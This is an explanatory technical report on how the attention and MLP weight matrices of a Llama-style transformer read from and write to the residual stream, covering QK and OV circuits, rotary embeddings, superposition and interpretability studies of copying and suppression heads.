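# What the Weight Matrices of a Transformer Language Model Do, and How They Are Read and Edited

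## What are the seven matrices, and where do they sit in a transformer?

A transformer is the neural network design behind almost every current language model. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation. Today's chat assistants use a decoder-only version, which takes a text and scores every possible next piece of it. It does this mostly by multiplying vectors (lists of numbers) by weight matrices (grids of numbers set during training). The matrices stay the same from one text to the next, so whatever the model retains from its training data must be in them or in a few much smaller sets of trained numbers. Researchers therefore study the weights when they want to explain a model or correct a fact in it without retraining.

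The model is a stack of layers that have the same structure but different weights. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward network), which processes each position separately. In the design that Meta's Llama models use, each layer has seven large matrices (Ichikawa, Kimura and colleagues, 2026, *OneComp*). The attention part has the query, key, value and output matrices (W_Q, W_K, W_V, W_O), and the MLP has the gate, up and down matrices (W_gate, W_up, W_down).

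### From tokens to scores

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. This report uses Llama 3.1 8B as its example, a model with about eight billion parameters and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. An embedding matrix holds a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and the model starts by looking up the vector for every token in the text.

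From then on the model keeps one vector per token position. Each layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. Because layers only ever add to it, its value at the end is a plain sum, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write out in full:

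final vector = embedding + (attention output + MLP output of layer 1) + (attention output + MLP output of layer 2) + …

After the last layer, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token. Each row gives a score for its token, called a logit. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 67%, 24% and 9%. The model picks a token, appends it to the text, and starts again.

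### One vector through one layer

Let x be the residual stream at one position as it enters a layer. The layer first makes a normalised copy, using a rule called RMSNorm:

x̂ = γ ⊙ x / √(mean(x²) + ε)

Here mean(x²) is the average of the squared entries, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, γ is a trained list of 4,096 multipliers, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The copy x̂ goes to the matrices, while x stays in the stream unchanged.

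Elhage and colleagues point out that the fixed part of normalisation, here γ, can be merged into the next matrix, which simplifies analysis by leaving only a division by a single number. That number depends on the whole of x, so deleting one component's contribution slightly rescales all the others. Most analyses ignore this rescaling and accept that their results are approximate.

Attention comes first. It consists of several heads that run in parallel, and for one head the computation at position t is:

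q_t = W_Q x̂_t,  k_s = W_K x̂_s,  v_s = W_V x̂_s

a_ts = softmax over s of (q_t · k_s / √d)

head output at t = W_O (Σ_s a_ts v_s)

The index s runs over every position from the start of the text up to t itself, since a decoder-only model cannot use tokens that come later. The query q_t, the keys k_s and the values v_s are short vectors of length d, which is 128 in the example model. The dot product q_t · k_s gives a score for each pair of positions. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights a_ts that add up to one, and the head averages the values with those weights. The output matrix then converts the average back into a vector of 4,096 numbers. (Llama models also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position before taking the dot product, so that distance can affect the score.)

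The division by √d is meant to help training. If the entries of a query and a key were independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have variance d, so with d = 128 typical scores would have a magnitude of around 11. Softmax on numbers that large puts nearly all the weight on one position, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this leaves almost no gradient.

The example model has 32 heads per layer. Code usually stacks their 32 averaged value vectors into one vector of 32 × 128 = 4,096 numbers and multiplies it by a single large W_O, which makes the heads look entangled. They are not. Cut W_O into 32 blocks of 128 columns, one per head, and write r¹ to r³² for the averaged value vectors. Then

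W_O r = W_O¹ r¹ + W_O² r² + … + W_O³² r³²

This is ordinary matrix algebra, and it means each head has its own output matrix and adds its own term to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues prefer this form because it lets a researcher study or remove one head without changing the terms from the layer's other heads. W_Q splits in the same way, into blocks of 128 rows. W_K and W_V have fewer blocks in this model because four query heads share each key head and value head.

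The layer adds the sum of the head outputs to x, giving x′, and makes a new normalised copy x̂′ for the MLP:

MLP output = W_down( SiLU(W_gate x̂′) ⊙ W_up x̂′ )

SiLU(z) = z · sigmoid(z),  sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Shazeer proposed this form, called SwiGLU, in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) as a replacement for an older MLP with two matrices. Each layer of the example model has 14,336 neurons, and each neuron consists of a row of W_gate, a row of W_up and a column of W_down. To compute a neuron's activation, the MLP takes the dot product of x̂′ with the gate row, applies SiLU, and multiplies the result by the dot product of x̂′ with the up row. It then scales the neuron's down column by the activation and adds it to the output.

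If the up row gives 2 and the gate row gives 4, SiLU returns about 3.93 and the activation is about 7.9. If the gate row gives −4 instead, SiLU returns about −0.07 and the activation is about −0.14, so the neuron contributes very little. The layer adds the sum of all the neurons' contributions to x′ and passes the result to the next layer.

### Five matrices read and two write

The query, key, value, gate and up matrices all multiply the normalised residual vector, so they are said to read from the residual stream. The output and down matrices produce the vectors that the layer adds to the stream, so they are said to write to it. These roles follow from the architecture alone and would be the same in a model with random weights. Claims that some head copies names, or that some neuron holds a fact about Paris, need evidence because they are about what training did to a particular model.

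The rows of a reading matrix and the columns of a writing matrix are directions in the residual stream. Multiplying by a reading matrix measures how far the input vector points along each row, while multiplying by a writing matrix produces a weighted sum of its columns.

*Beyond Outliers* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) groups the matrices a little differently. It sorts a layer's weights into "detectors" and "writers" to choose which layers should keep higher numerical precision when a model is compressed. It counts query, key, gate and up as detectors, but treats value and output as one combined matrix, W_O W_V, and calls it a writer. The two schemes differ only in grouping, since W_V takes its input from the residual stream and the product W_O W_V writes to it.

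The distinction matters for both explaining and altering a behaviour, because a matrix's place limits what a change to it can do directly. Editing W_Q or W_K changes only which positions a head draws on, while editing W_V or W_O changes only what the head takes from them. Changing a neuron's gate or up row affects when and how strongly the neuron is active, and changing its down column affects what it adds when active. These effects are separate only within the edited layer, since every later layer receives the altered stream. Barez and colleagues also stress that confirming a mechanism through causal experiments does not automatically give reliable control over the behaviour it helps to produce.

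### Sizes and names

Meta's Llama Team (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, give the 8B model 32 layers, a width of 4,096, an MLP width of 14,336, 32 attention heads and 8 key-value heads. The head width of 128 follows from dividing 4,096 by 32. With vectors as columns, so that a query is W_Q x̂, the shapes are:

| Matrix | Usual name in code | Rows × columns | Parameters | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
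| W_Q | q_proj | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8M | reads |
| W_K | k_proj | 1,024 × 4,096 | 4.2M | reads |
| W_V | v_proj | 1,024 × 4,096 | 4.2M | reads |
| W_O | o_proj | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8M | writes |
| W_gate | gate_proj | 14,336 × 4,096 | 58.7M | reads |
| W_up | up_proj | 14,336 × 4,096 | 58.7M | reads |
| W_down | down_proj | 4,096 × 14,336 | 58.7M | writes |

Attention has about 41.9 million parameters per layer and the MLP has about 176.2 million, so the MLP holds about 81% of the parameters in the seven matrices. Its share is about 82% in the 70B and 405B models of the same family. Over 32 layers, the seven matrices have 6.98 billion parameters in total. The embedding and unembedding matrices account for nearly all of the remaining billion or so. A parameter count doesn't show what the parameters do, so the MLP's large share is weak evidence by itself that facts are stored there, though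 it is sometimes cited as a reason to expect this.

The table uses the names from the widely used Hugging Face library, but names vary in other code and papers. Hanspal (2024), in *Decoding Llama3*, writes the gate, up and down matrices as W1, W3 and W2, in that order. Shazeer calls the up matrix V, although it has nothing to do with attention values. In PyTorch's code for building Llama 3, output_proj is the unembedding, so "output" does not always mean W_O. Many papers also write vectors as rows, which puts the matrix on the right and swaps its rows and columns.

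### Directions and superposition

Reading the weights is informative only if directions in the residual stream have meaning. Suppose the model adds a vector w to the stream whenever a text is in French, scaled by its confidence that the text is French. A row of a later weight matrix that points along w will then pick up that amount, as long as everything else in the stream is nearly perpendicular to w. The linear representation hypothesis is that models represent concepts in this way, as a sum of directions, each scaled by the strength of its concept.

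Elhage and colleagues observe that if you rotated the whole residual stream, and rotated every matrix that touches it to match, the model would behave identically. A single coordinate, such as the 17th number in the vector, is therefore not a natural place to look for a concept.

Experiments support the idea that directions can be meaningful. Barez and colleagues cite work that found a direction in the residual stream that can push a model towards or away from refusing requests. They add that this direction may be only one of several structures involved in refusal, so finding it does not show that it is the model's whole representation of refusal.

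At most 4,096 directions can be mutually perpendicular in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The example model has about 31 times that many tokens in its vocabulary, and its layers contain 458,752 neurons in total, each with its own write direction, so the token and neuron directions can't all be perpendicular. Superposition is the idea that models represent more features than they have dimensions, with some interference between features as a result.

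*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a small case. Three unit vectors lie in a plane at 120° to one another, and each stands for a feature that is either absent or positive. If only the first feature is present, with strength t, the dot products of the resulting vector with the three unit vectors are t, −t/2 and −t/2. Setting the negative numbers to zero recovers the feature strengths exactly, so two dimensions have carried three features. But if all three features are present with equal strength, the vectors cancel to zero, which is indistinguishable from no features being present. Superposition works when features are sparse, meaning few are present at once.

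Many directions can be closer to perpendicular to one another in a high-dimensional space than in a plane. The Welch bound, which Shi and colleagues review, sets a minimum for the largest overlap between any two directions in a set. For 128,000 unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions, that minimum is a dot product of about 0.015, which is less than one degree from perpendicular. Overlaps in real arrangements can be well above the bound, and many small overlaps can add up if many features are present together.

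We are less certain about how much trained language models rely on superposition than about the geometry. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated superposition in small artificial networks but called it "very unclear" what carries over to real ones, and Barez and colleagues still list it as a hypothesis. If superposition does hold at scale, a row that lines up well with one feature will also respond, more weakly, to every feature that overlaps with it, so any label a researcher gives a single row or column is approximate.

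## How do the query and key matrices decide where a head looks?

W_Q and W_K affect a head's output only through the scores it gives to pairs of positions. Let x_i be the normalised residual vector at the position that gathers information, and x_j the vector at a position it can draw on, which is either i itself or an earlier one. Leaving out rotation and the constant division by √d for now, the score is

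q_i · k_j = (W_Q x_i)ᵀ (W_K x_j) = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j

where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. Elhage and colleagues use this form to write the attention pattern without mentioning queries or keys at all. The product W_Qᵀ W_K is the head's QK matrix. Real code never multiplies it out, because that would be very inefficient, but it determines every score the head can give.

In the example model, each head's QK matrix is 4,096 × 4,096. Its rank (the number of independent directions it can respond to) is at most 128, because queries and keys have only 128 entries. Let a_1 to a_128 be the rows of the head's W_Q and b_1 to b_128 the rows of its W_K, all written as columns. Then

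W_Qᵀ W_K = a_1 b_1ᵀ + a_2 b_2ᵀ + … + a_128 b_128ᵀ

score = (a_1 · x_i)(b_1 · x_j) + … + (a_128 · x_i)(b_128 · x_j)

Each term in the score multiplies a measurement of one position by a measurement of the other. On both the query side and the key side, at least 3,968 mutually perpendicular directions have no effect on the score, so one head's attention depends on a small part of the residual stream.

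Many different pairs of matrices give the same product. If you double every entry of W_Q and halve every entry of W_K, all the scores stay the same. More generally, you can multiply W_Q by any invertible 128 × 128 matrix M and W_K by the inverse of Mᵀ, and the two changes cancel. (Rotation, described below, narrows the choice of M.)

### A head of width one

Take a residual stream with two dimensions and a head whose queries and keys are single numbers. W_Q has one row, w_q = (1, 0), and W_K has one row, w_k = (0, 1). The QK matrix is

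w_q w_kᵀ = [0 1; 0 0]

with the semicolon separating its rows. The score is therefore the first coordinate of x_i times the second coordinate of x_j. Suppose token A has the vector (2, 0) and token B has the vector (1, 1). A can attend to B only if B comes first, and the reverse.

| Text | Attending from | Attending to | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B A | A | B | 2 × 1 = 2 | 88% |
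| B A | A | A | 2 × 0 = 0 | 12% |
| A B | B | A | 1 × 0 = 0 | 27% |
| A B | B | B | 1 × 1 = 1 | 73% |

A's score for B is 2, while B's score for A is 0. The two scores would always match only if the QK matrix were symmetric, which the architecture doesn't require. Training a model to predict each token from the ones before it also seems to work against symmetry. *The underlying structures of self-attention* (2025) derives that this kind of training leads to directional updates of the QK matrix, while training that uses context on both sides leads to approximately symmetric updates.

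The same head also shows why the rows are hard to interpret separately. If we replace w_q with (−5, 0) and w_k with (0, −0.2), the query row points the opposite way and is five times as long, but the product and the table are unchanged.

Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so anything that adds the same amount to every score from one position has no effect. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) splits queries and keys into an average part and a part specific to the token, which gives four terms:

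q · k = q̄ · k̄ + q′ · k̄ + q̄ · k′ + q′ · k′

Here q̄ and k̄ are the average query and key, and q′ and k′ are the deviations from them. If queries and keys aren't rotated by position, the terms of the attention score that contain k̄ are the same for every position a head could attend to, so they cancel in the softmax. The term q̄ · k′ gives certain tokens higher scores whatever the query, and only q′ · k′ depends on how well a particular query and key match. A head can therefore attend strongly to a token because of q̄ · k′, even without a specific match.

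### Rotary position embedding

So far the score depends only on the two vectors. Llama models add distance through rotary position embedding, or RoPE. The 128 entries of each query and key form 64 pairs, and the model treats each pair as a point in a plane. It rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. Because it rotates queries and keys in the same way, only the difference between their positions survives in the dot product, as Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, show:

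score = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ R W_K x_j

R is a fixed rotation that depends only on j − i, so the head in effect has a separate QK matrix for each distance, all built from the same W_Q and W_K. This leaves fewer ways to change W_Q and W_K together without changing the attention scores. Within each pair of entries, you can still rotate queries and keys by the same angle, or stretch one and shrink the other by the same factor, but in general you can't mix entries from different pairs.

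The fastest pair turns by one radian (about 57°) per token, and the slowest by about 1/10,000 of a radian in the original design and roughly 1/500,000 in Llama 3. This range lets a head use content, distance or both.

A head can match on distance alone by using a fast pair. Suppose W_Q and W_K read something that every residual vector shares, so that all tokens have the same query and the same key in this pair. If the query is offset from the key by one step of rotation, the score for a token n places back is proportional to cos(n − 1). With a strength of 10, the previous token scores 10, and the current token and the one two places back each score 5.4. But the token seven places back scores 9.6, because the pair has almost completed a full turn. A reliable previous-token head therefore needs several pairs that turn at different rates.

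Slowly rotating pairs are suited to matching on content. A pair that rotates 1/500,000 of a radian per token turns only 0.002 radians over a gap of 1,000 tokens, which hardly changes the score. The head's total score is a sum over all 64 pairs, so the head can use some pairs to match on content and others to match on distance.

Barbero and colleagues found all of these in Gemma 7B, an open model from Google. They measured the average length of the queries and keys in each pair, which limits how much that pair can contribute. Most of the length was in the slow pairs. Two heads in the first layer stood out for using the fast pairs. One attended to the current token and the other to the previous token. They also proved that a head without position encoding can't produce either pattern, since it can't tell repeated tokens apart. Another head attended to the previous token if it was an apostrophe,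 and otherwise to the marker at the start of the text.

Their results also count against the common explanation that RoPE helps by making attention fade with distance. They showed that for any query and any distance, some key scores highest at exactly that distance. They suspected that slow pairs carry meaning and that their slight rotation is a nuisance in long texts. To test this, they trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models from scratch with the rotation removed from the slowest quarter of the pairs. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell slightly on one dataset (from 4.463 to 4.441) and barely changed on another. This is consistent with their account, but the improvement is small and they tested only an 8,000-token context.

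In *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) made the distinction precise. A head acts positionally on a text if its scores stay in place when you shuffle the vectors at earlier positions, and symbolically if the scores move with the vectors. They proved that a head can do both only if it gives those positions equal scores. They also swapped blocks of text in prompts that listed 256 people and their favourite colours, and measured how attention moved in Gemma 2, Qwen 2 and Llama 3 models. Slow pairs behaved symbolically and moderately fast ones positionally. The fastest pairs sometimes scored high on both measures, which the proof links to nearly uniform attention.

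A head can still use content and distance together, but it is then neither purely positional nor purely symbolic. Urrutia and colleagues use finding the most recent occurrence of a repeated symbol as an example of a task that needs both. They proved that one head with two rotation rates can solve it, but the one-head model they trained with a single rate could not.

### Splitting a score into features

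The formula gives a single number for each pair of positions, and a researcher usually wants to know what in the two vectors produced it. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic use the fact that the score is linear in each vector separately. They first train sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that approximate each residual vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. If x_i contains feature f with strength α and x_j contains feature g with strength β, that pair of features contributes

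α β (fᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K g)

to the score. With strengths of 2 and 3 and a bracketed value of 0.5, the contribution is 3. The contributions of all feature pairs, plus terms for a bias and for whatever the autoencoder missed, add up to the score exactly. Kamath and colleagues call these contributions QK attributions, and rank them by size.

The researchers applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The heads involved attended to the first "Sally" partly because it was a name and partly because features for the name of an aunt or uncle were active there. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle features from the keys of these heads, leaving them in place elsewhere, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the model's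 heads for this. When they froze the attention of the other heads, intervening on fewer than half as many was enough, so they suspect that other heads compensate when some stop attending.

When "Aunt Mary Sue" replaced "Aunt Sally", the attention scores came from at least two separate matches. "Mary" on the query side interacted with "token after Mary" on the key side, and aunt-or-uncle features on the two sides interacted with each other. Interactions between one match's features and the other's were weak. A rank-one QK matrix could not keep the two matches separate, because it reduces each position to a single number.

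When a model was asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads attended from the colour to "banana" if the two matched, and others did so if they didn't match. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries changed the answer from yes to no. The same heads appeared to distinguish the correct sum 18 + 5 = 23 from the incorrect 18 + 6 = 23.

These interventions are good evidence that the features affect attention in the chosen examples, but they don't show how often the mechanisms operate elsewhere. The method as presented also leaves out rotary position embeddings, and although it explains individual attention scores, it doesn't automatically explain why one position gets more weight than another after the softmax. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) instead splits W_Q and W_K themselves into parts and studies how pairs of those parts interact.

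### Comparing keys that match with keys that don't

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, look for the parts of a query and key that carry one chosen property, with no need for a feature dictionary. For each query q, they take a key k⁺ that matches it on the property and a key k⁻ that does not, and try to keep everything else the same. Averaging over many examples, they compute

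ΔC = average of q k⁺ᵀ − average of q k⁻ᵀ

Whatever the two kinds of key have in common should cancel. Singular value decomposition then writes ΔC as a sum of rank-one matrices in order of importance. The number of these matrices needed to account for 99% of ΔC's squared size is an estimate of how many dimensions the property takes up. Their vectors show where the property lies in the queries and in the keys.

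They first checked the method on single heads trained to retrieve items by two hidden properties of known dimension. It correctly recovered the dimension of each property when the head was wide enough to hold the two separately. In narrower heads, the properties shared dimensions (superposition), and the estimates became unreliable.

Some attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct pick out the items of a requested category from a list. Each of five categories (fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries) took up a single dimension. Swapping the keys' components in this five-dimensional space moved far more attention from an item in the requested category to one outside it than swapping their components in a random five-dimensional space did. Some attention did not move, so the heads must also use something that the method didn't capture.

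A second set of prompts put nine objects in nine labelled boxes and asked which box held a given object. Lee and colleagues separated two cues, the object's position in the list and its identity. Position usually took up two or three dimensions, and identity nine or ten. Swapping either cue moved some attention to a different box, and swapping both moved most of it. The team also ran both kinds of intervention on Qwen 3 4B Instruct.

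Because the score is linear in the query, the researchers could divide the score into an order part, an identity part and a remainder. In their example, the first two parts left a visible remainder unexplained. The main limitation is that a researcher must decide in advance which property to look for. The model may also divide properties differently from the researcher. In the toy heads, a property that the researchers had defined as a single unit often split into independent components.

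### Unusually large queries and keys

Some entries of queries and keys are much larger than the rest. In *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025) call an entry massive if its size over a whole text is more than five times the average for its head. They found clusters of massive entries in the queries and keys of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and other models with RoPE, but not in the values. The clusters lay in the pairs of entries that RoPE rotates slowly, often at similar places in different heads. GPT-2, OPT and other models without RoPE did not have them.

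To see what these entries do, Jin and colleagues replaced the largest ones with an average while the model processed the prompt. They then compared accuracy on tasks that depend on the prompt with accuracy on questions about facts the model learned in training. The table gives both, in per cent, before and after the replacement.

| Task | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a number hidden in filler text | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 1 |
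| Maths word problems (GSM8K) | 81.3 → 15.1 | 76.9 → 4.0 | 86.6 → 16.1 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) | 94.7 → 1.8 | 95.4 → 11.0 | 96.8 → 6.5 |
| Facts about cities, yes or no | 99.7 → 76.4 | 99.4 → 88.2 | 97.7 → 81.5 |
| Facts about art, yes or no | 84.0 → 68.0 | 93.5 → 64.0 | 96.0 → 69.5 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that the large values matter for using information in the context and much less for recalling facts. The collapse on the hidden-number task is strong evidence for the claim about context. The evidence for the claim about facts is weaker than it appears from the table, because guessing already scores about 50% on yes-or-no questions. On art facts, Llama 3 8B's margin above chance fell by about two-thirds, from 43.5 points to 14.

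Guessing between positive and negative on the film reviews should also score about 50%, so 11% suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer. Its text on this task also became highly repetitive. Some of the damage may therefore be to the model's ability to write an answer, which the yes-or-no questions hardly test. Replacing the smallest entries instead changed almost nothing, but this was a weak control because small entries contribute little to a dot product anyway.

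A test with the same answer format on both sides is more convincing. Jin and colleagues told the models that New York had become a city in the United Kingdom, then asked whether it was still in the United States. On questions like this, the intact Llama and Qwen models scored about 50% and the damaged ones scored clearly higher, apparently because the false context influenced them less.

The large values' contribution to the score is less clear. If a slowly rotating pair had the same large entry in every key, it would add nearly the same amount to every score, and softmax would cancel it. Since the replacement does so much harm, these entries or the rotation applied to them must differ in some way between positions.

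### Is the query "what I seek" and the key "what I offer"?

Introductions to attention often say that a query expresses what a token is looking for and a key expresses what a token has to offer, which is partly right. Each token does have two separate roles, so the score between two tokens can depend on which one supplies the query. A token's key also depends only on its own residual vector and position, so it is the same for every later query. Many of the matches in Claude 3.5 Haiku fit the description well, such as a query for a correct answer matching a key that marks one.

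You can't tell what a head responds to from W_Q or W_K alone. The width-one head, for example, behaved the same with its query row pointing in opposite directions. A claim about what a head responds to has to be about the product of the two matrices, or about the family of products for different distances. Likewise, the effect of editing W_Q depends on W_K.

A query can also favor tokens that don't match it, although "seeking" suggests that it looks for something similar or related. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that does this. The test used 185 sentences, each of which listed five cities as belonging to one country, with one city wrongly included. In 98% of them, the head attended most from the country's name to the foreign city. The average cosine similarity between countries and their own cities (on a scale from −1 to 1) was +0.17 in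 the residual stream, but −0.47 between the head's queries and keys, after subtracting averages. The negative sign comes from the product of W_Q and W_K, whereas the exact cosine also depends on how that product is divided between the two matrices.

A head can look for more than one thing. Another head that Luger and colleagues studied connected the two tokens of years such as 1776, the parts of long words, and successive line breaks. A head's attention weights must add up to one even when no token is relevant, which is why the apostrophe head in Gemma attends to the start of the text in such cases.

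### Why an attention pattern is not an explanation

An attention pattern shows how much weight a head gave to each position, but not which part of the vectors produced that weight. In the box prompts, a head that uses the order of the list and a head that uses the object's name can both attend to the correct box, so their patterns would look alike.

The token at a position can also be a poor guide to what its vector contains. In a text about a trip to Zambia, Luger and colleagues found their country-and-city head attending from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to a seemingly irrelevant "a". An earlier head had copied Zambia-related features to the position of the "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to the "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. When they used other African countries instead, it was mostly higher than 0.08, with a median of 0.27.

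Jain and Wallace argued in 2019 that "attention is not explanation" because attention weights correlated poorly with other measures of what mattered to a model's output. Others replied that the weights can be informative under some conditions. The correlation is poor partly because W_V and W_O determine what a head takes from a position. A head can therefore put 90% of its weight on a token and still add almost nothing to the residual stream.

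## What do the value and output matrices write, and which later parts read it?

At position i, a head averages the values with its attention weights and multiplies the result by W_O. Both steps are linear, so W_O can move inside the sum:

head output at i = W_O (Σ_j a_ij W_V x_j) = Σ_j a_ij W_O W_V x_j

Each position j contributes one vector, W_O W_V x_j, to a head's output, scaled by its attention weight. The product W_O W_V is the head's OV matrix, or W_OV. If you record a head's attention weights and hold them fixed, as Elhage and colleagues suggest, its output is a linear function of the vectors it reads, so you can study what the head moves separately from which positions it attends to.

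The width-one head used earlier shows how the two parts combine. Give it W_V = (0, 1) and a W_O whose single column is (3, 0), so that

W_OV = [0 3; 0 0]

This matrix turns token B, with vector (1, 1), into (3, 0), and token A, with vector (2, 0), into (0, 0). In the text "B A", the head at A puts 88% of its attention on B and adds 0.88 × (3, 0) = (2.64, 0) to the stream. In "A B", the head at B puts 27% of its attention on A, and that 27% adds nothing.

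When no token is relevant, trained heads attend to a default position whose value vector is small, so they write little. Elhage and colleagues therefore plot each attention weight multiplied by the length of the value vector at the attended position, which shows how large a vector the head moves from there.

### Why researchers study the two matrices as one

If you multiply W_V by any invertible 128 × 128 matrix M and W_O by the inverse of M, W_OV and the head's output stay the same. A single row of W_V or a single entry of a value vector therefore has no fixed meaning. Rotary embedding restricts the equivalent choice of matrix for queries and keys, but it doesn't act on values.

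In the example model, W_OV is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of rank at most 128. A head can therefore read at most 128 independent directions from a position, and everything it writes lies in a subspace of at most 128 dimensions. It doesn't transfer the rest of x_j, even if it gives position j all its attention.

### How eigenvalues reveal copying

To see what a head does to the model's predictions, you can extend its OV matrix to the vocabulary at both ends:

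M = W_U W_OV W_E

W_E is the embedding matrix, with one column per token, and W_U is the unembedding matrix. Each token's column of M lists how much each logit changes when the head attends fully to that token. Apart from normalisation, this is exact only if the attended position holds just the token's embedding and no later layer changes the result. M would have about 16 billion entries in the example model, so researchers need a way to summarise it.

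A copying head raises the logit of whatever token it attends to, which makes the diagonal of M positive. Elhage and colleagues use the eigenvalues of M to detect copying heads. An eigenvector of M is a weighted combination of tokens that M only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. If the eigenvalue is positive, attending to those tokens raises the logits of the same tokens. For example, a group of plural nouns might raise one another's logits. A random matrix should have as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, so a large majority of positive ones is a sign of copying. In a one-layer model without MLPs, Elhage and colleagues judged 10 of the 12 heads to be copying heads.

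The calculation takes much less compute than you would expect from the size of M. If the matrix products PQ and QP both exist, they have the same nonzero eigenvalues. So W_U W_O W_V W_E has the same nonzero eigenvalues as W_V W_E W_U W_O, which is only 128 × 128.

The test can still mislead. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, so positive eigenvalues mean only that the head copies on average. Take a vocabulary of two tokens and

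M = [4 5; −1 −1]

Both eigenvalues are positive (about 2.62 and 0.38), but attending to the second token lowers that token's own logit by 1. Heads can also copy less literally than the diagonal suggests. In somewhat larger models, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose pronouns and verb forms.

Splitting a head into two matrices also limits what it can represent. In a one-layer model, a head that attends from "in" and "at" back to "keep" can raise the logits of "mind" and "bay". This favors "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", but also "keep in bay" and "keep at mind", because the OV matrix's output doesn't depend on the token the head attends from. Elhage and colleagues found many errors of this kind in the weights.

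### Heads that suppress a repeated token

Some heads do the opposite of copying. The best-studied one in GPT-2 small, an open model with 12 layers of 12 heads, is L10H7 (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero). McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Copy Suppression* with the phrase "All's fair in love and". Earlier layers predict a second "love", since the word has just appeared. L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

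In the head's token-to-token map, computed with the first MLP's output for each token in place of its embedding, the token's own entry was among the ten most negative in its column for 84.7% of the vocabulary. On real text, when the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten it suppressed most in 78% of cases. The QK matrix also fits this account. With the unembedding vector of a predicted token as the query, the best-matching key was that same token for 95.7% of the vocabulary.

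McDougall and colleagues then tested how much of the head's behavior this explains. They kept only the part of its output that lowered the logit of the token it came from, and only for the 5% of tokens in the context that the model was predicting most strongly. They replaced everything else with averages. The reduced head accounted for 76.9% of L10H7's direct effect on the output probabilities across ordinary web text. Few claims about a head have been tested this broadly, though selecting the 5% requires the model's running predictions as well as its weights.

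The same behaviour appears in other models. McDougall and colleagues found weaker instances in Pythia, a family of open models. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) reports suppressive OV matrices in Llama 2, in the heads that mattered most when a prompt forbade a certain word.

It is less clear why such heads form. One theory from McDougall and colleagues is that these heads correct other heads that learned to copy too readily. Training checkpoints give this some support. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, gave Pythia models unfinished sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. The correct next word is "Mary", which has appeared only once. Early in training, the 160-million-parameter model preferred the repeated name and chose correctly between the two names only 32% of the time, but it recovered soon afterwards.

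They traced part of the error to a set of copying heads. When they replaced these heads' value vectors at the first "John" with those for a different name, the heads' support shifted to the new name. They left the attention weights unchanged, so this is direct evidence that the values carry the name. The head that does most of the suppression in the finished 160M model gave the repeated name less than 1% of its attention at this stage. Transplanting the suppressing head's finished weights into early checkpoints of three models recovered 35–68% of the total improvement from training. Suppression therefore developed after copying, as the theory predicts, although the order alone doesn't show that one caused the other.

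### How one head's write enters another head

A head's write stays in the stream, so every later matrix that reads the stream can pick it up. Call the earlier head 1 and the later head 2. Let w_j be what head 1 writes at position j, and x̄_j everything else in the stream there. Leaving out rotation and the rescaling by normalisation, head 2's score for positions i and j is

(x̄_i + w_i)ᵀ W_QK (x̄_j + w_j) = x̄_iᵀ W_QK x̄_j + x̄_iᵀ W_QK w_j + w_iᵀ W_QK x̄_j + w_iᵀ W_QK w_j

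The first term doesn't involve head 1. In the second, head 1's write enters through the key, and in the third through the query. The last term needs both. Head 1's write can also change head 2's values, which affects what head 2 moves and leaves its scores alone. Each w is W_OV(1) times the average of the vectors that head 1 read, which gives a matrix product for each route:

| Name | What the write changes in head 2 | Product |
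|---|---|---|
| K-composition | keys | W_QK(2) W_OV(1) |
| Q-composition | queries | W_QK(2)ᵀ W_OV(1) |
| V-composition | values | W_OV(2) W_OV(1) |

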